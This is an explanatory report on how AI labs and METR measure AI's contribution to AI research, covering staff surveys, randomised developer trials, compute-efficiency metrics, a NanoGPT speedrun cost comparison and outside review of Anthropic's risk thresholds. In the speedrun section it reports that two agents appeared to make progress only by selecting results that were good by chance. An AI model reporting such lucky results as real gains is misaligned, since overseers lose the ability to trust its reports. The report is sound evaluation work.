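An agent can succeed at every task it is given without helping to decide what the tasks should be. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* therefore tries to estimate how much of the research and development AI performs itself. Based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, it estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, September 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Led" here still means working under human supervision.

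The 26% share of work doesn't directly measure how much faster research progresses. If that work had once taken 26% of the staff's time and now took none, the overall speed-up would be 1.35 times under Amdahl's law. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller, because people still have to supervise the work they don't lead.

### What Anthropic's staff believe

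In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

People can consider a model a powerful tool without believing it can work alone. In a separate survey of 18 staff, which METR (2026) cites, only four thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its harness.

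METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. It found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, the wording and detail of its questions, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

### METR's trials with software developers

METR's doubts about self-reports come partly from an experiment it ran between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They believed AI had made them faster, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. On average, their estimates of AI's effect were wrong by about 40 percentage points.

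The slowdown finding is out of date because the tools date from early 2025. The developers' misjudgement matters more today, although nobody has shown that people misjudge current agents by as much.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) gives these results, where a negative number means that tasks took less time with AI:

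| Developers | Change in time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so the experiment didn't establish that AI helped. METR still thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than they had been a year before, and that the experiment missed much of the gain.

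Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave them less reason to accept that condition. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Leaving a few tasks out of an experiment can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take five hours by hand and 4% less with AI, plus one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the total time by about 30%, from 65 hours to about 45. If the developer withholds the 20-hour task, the measured saving will be 4%.

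Other problems arose after METR had assigned the tasks. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and struggled to say how long the first task had taken. METR could randomise by developer instead of by task, so that each person either always or never uses AI. This would stop developers from choosing tasks to suit the experiment, but even more of them might refuse to join.

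### Speed and value

METR (2026) tried to avoid these problems by analysing records of seven of its own technical staff using Claude Code in January 2026. It estimated that they completed the tasks they gave to Claude about 1.5 to 13 times faster than they would have by hand. METR calls this a soft upper bound on the real benefit, because doing some tasks ten times faster doesn't mean creating ten times as much value.

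Suppose a researcher used to spend a 40-hour week analysing data. With an agent, the same analysis takes 20 hours. The researcher spends the other 20 building charts that would have taken 100 hours by hand but are worth as much as ten hours of analysis. In 40 hours, the researcher has done work that would have taken 140 hours by hand, a speed-up of 3.5 times. But the value of the week's work has risen by only a quarter, from 40 hours of analysis to the equivalent of 50.

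METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times faster. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Under one of these wordings, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

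Even the lower figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two of them and judged that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts could be overrepresented.

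Even when people really get more done, their organisation may not speed up much, because the extra work can pile up at a later stage, such as testing and checking. Anthropic reports that its staff now produce far more new ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

### Measuring research progress directly

A direct measure of AI research progress would be how much capability a company gains for a given amount of computing power and labour. Dividing that gain by a credible estimate of what the company would have gained without agents, using the same resources, would show how much the agents contribute.

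*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and the consequences of that automation. The metric closest to a direct measure of progress is compute efficiency, which is how much less computing power a company needs each year to reach the same performance. If reaching a certain score took 100 units of computing power last year and takes 25 this year, efficiency has improved fourfold.

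Such a gain can have causes other than agents, including better data. Some methods also save more as models get larger. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the design behind current language models, and an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A company can therefore appear to have found better methods when it has only trained larger models.

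Estimating progress without agents is harder still. Take the fourfold improvement as given, and suppose that efficiency used to improve threefold each year. Because these gains multiply, one compares their logarithms: ln 4 / ln 3 is 1.26, so progress is 26% faster than before. But nobody can observe what this year would have been like without agents, and different assumptions give very different answers:

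| Assumed improvement without agents | Possible reason | Implied pace with agents |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | The company has more staff and chips than before | 1.11 times as fast |
| 3-fold | The old trend would have continued | 1.26 times as fast |
| 2.5-fold | Easy improvements are running out | 1.51 times as fast |

A controlled comparison would give a better estimate. Chan and colleagues propose giving the same research tasks to people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. A company could also give a new agent to half of its teams a few months early and compare the two groups' progress, although the other teams would benefit from any code and ideas the first group shared. Both designs would face the problem METR had, that people don't want to work without AI.

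Some of the other proposed metrics are easier to collect and could help when read together. If researchers spent less time writing code and more time reviewing agents' work, that would be good evidence of automation. A rise in the share of research spending that goes to computing would also be good evidence, unless chip prices had risen or the company had started a larger training run. Headcount is harder to interpret, because a company might hire more people while human judgement is still the bottleneck.

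Totals can also be misleading. In August 2026, OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on GPT-6 Astra, its best model. During the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the total barely changed because researchers moved to other models and made up about 85% of the drop.

Chan and colleagues warn that most of these measures show automation only after it has happened. Agents could also take over nearly every task while one human decision still limited the pace of research. Automating that decision could then speed up progress dramatically while hardly changing the metrics.

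### Progress per dollar

METR compared agents' progress on a single well-defined problem with an estimate of what people would achieve for the same money. The problem was the main track of the NanoGPT Speedrun, which scores training time instead of steps. METR calls the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress the expenditure horizon. The agent is the better value only below that budget.

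METR interviewed two experienced contestants and estimated that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, which costs roughly $2,500. It then spent more than $10,000 on six runs in which agents tried to improve the record from March 2026. The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, the amount at which an agent and a person would each have achieved an improvement of about 1.2%.

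All the agents appeared to make progress during their runs. When METR retested the final programs, the gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, because those models had only selected results that were good by chance. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. METR thinks the contest's organiser would accept only about 70% of the best models' changes.

METR concludes that agents working alone were not dramatically speeding up progress on this problem. Its estimate of human cost is rough, and its harness may have wasted money on experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR also didn't test people working with agents, which is how most research at AI companies happens. It published the results in July 2026, a month before newer models did much better in Prime Intellect's tests on another track of the contest.

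### Estimates for a whole company

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic estimated in August 2026 that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, well below the fourfold gain its staff had reported in March. Some of the difference is expected, because a researcher's output can rise much faster than the company's progress.

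At the time of Chan and colleagues' paper, Anthropic's safety policy set the threshold for automated research at a factor of two, meaning two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace compressed into one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which contains the August assessment, updated that threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

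METR's October estimate that research at Anthropic was running at nearly twice its earlier pace draws on private data that no benchmark includes. But outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Although METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations similar access, which would at least show whether different groups reach the same estimate from the same data.
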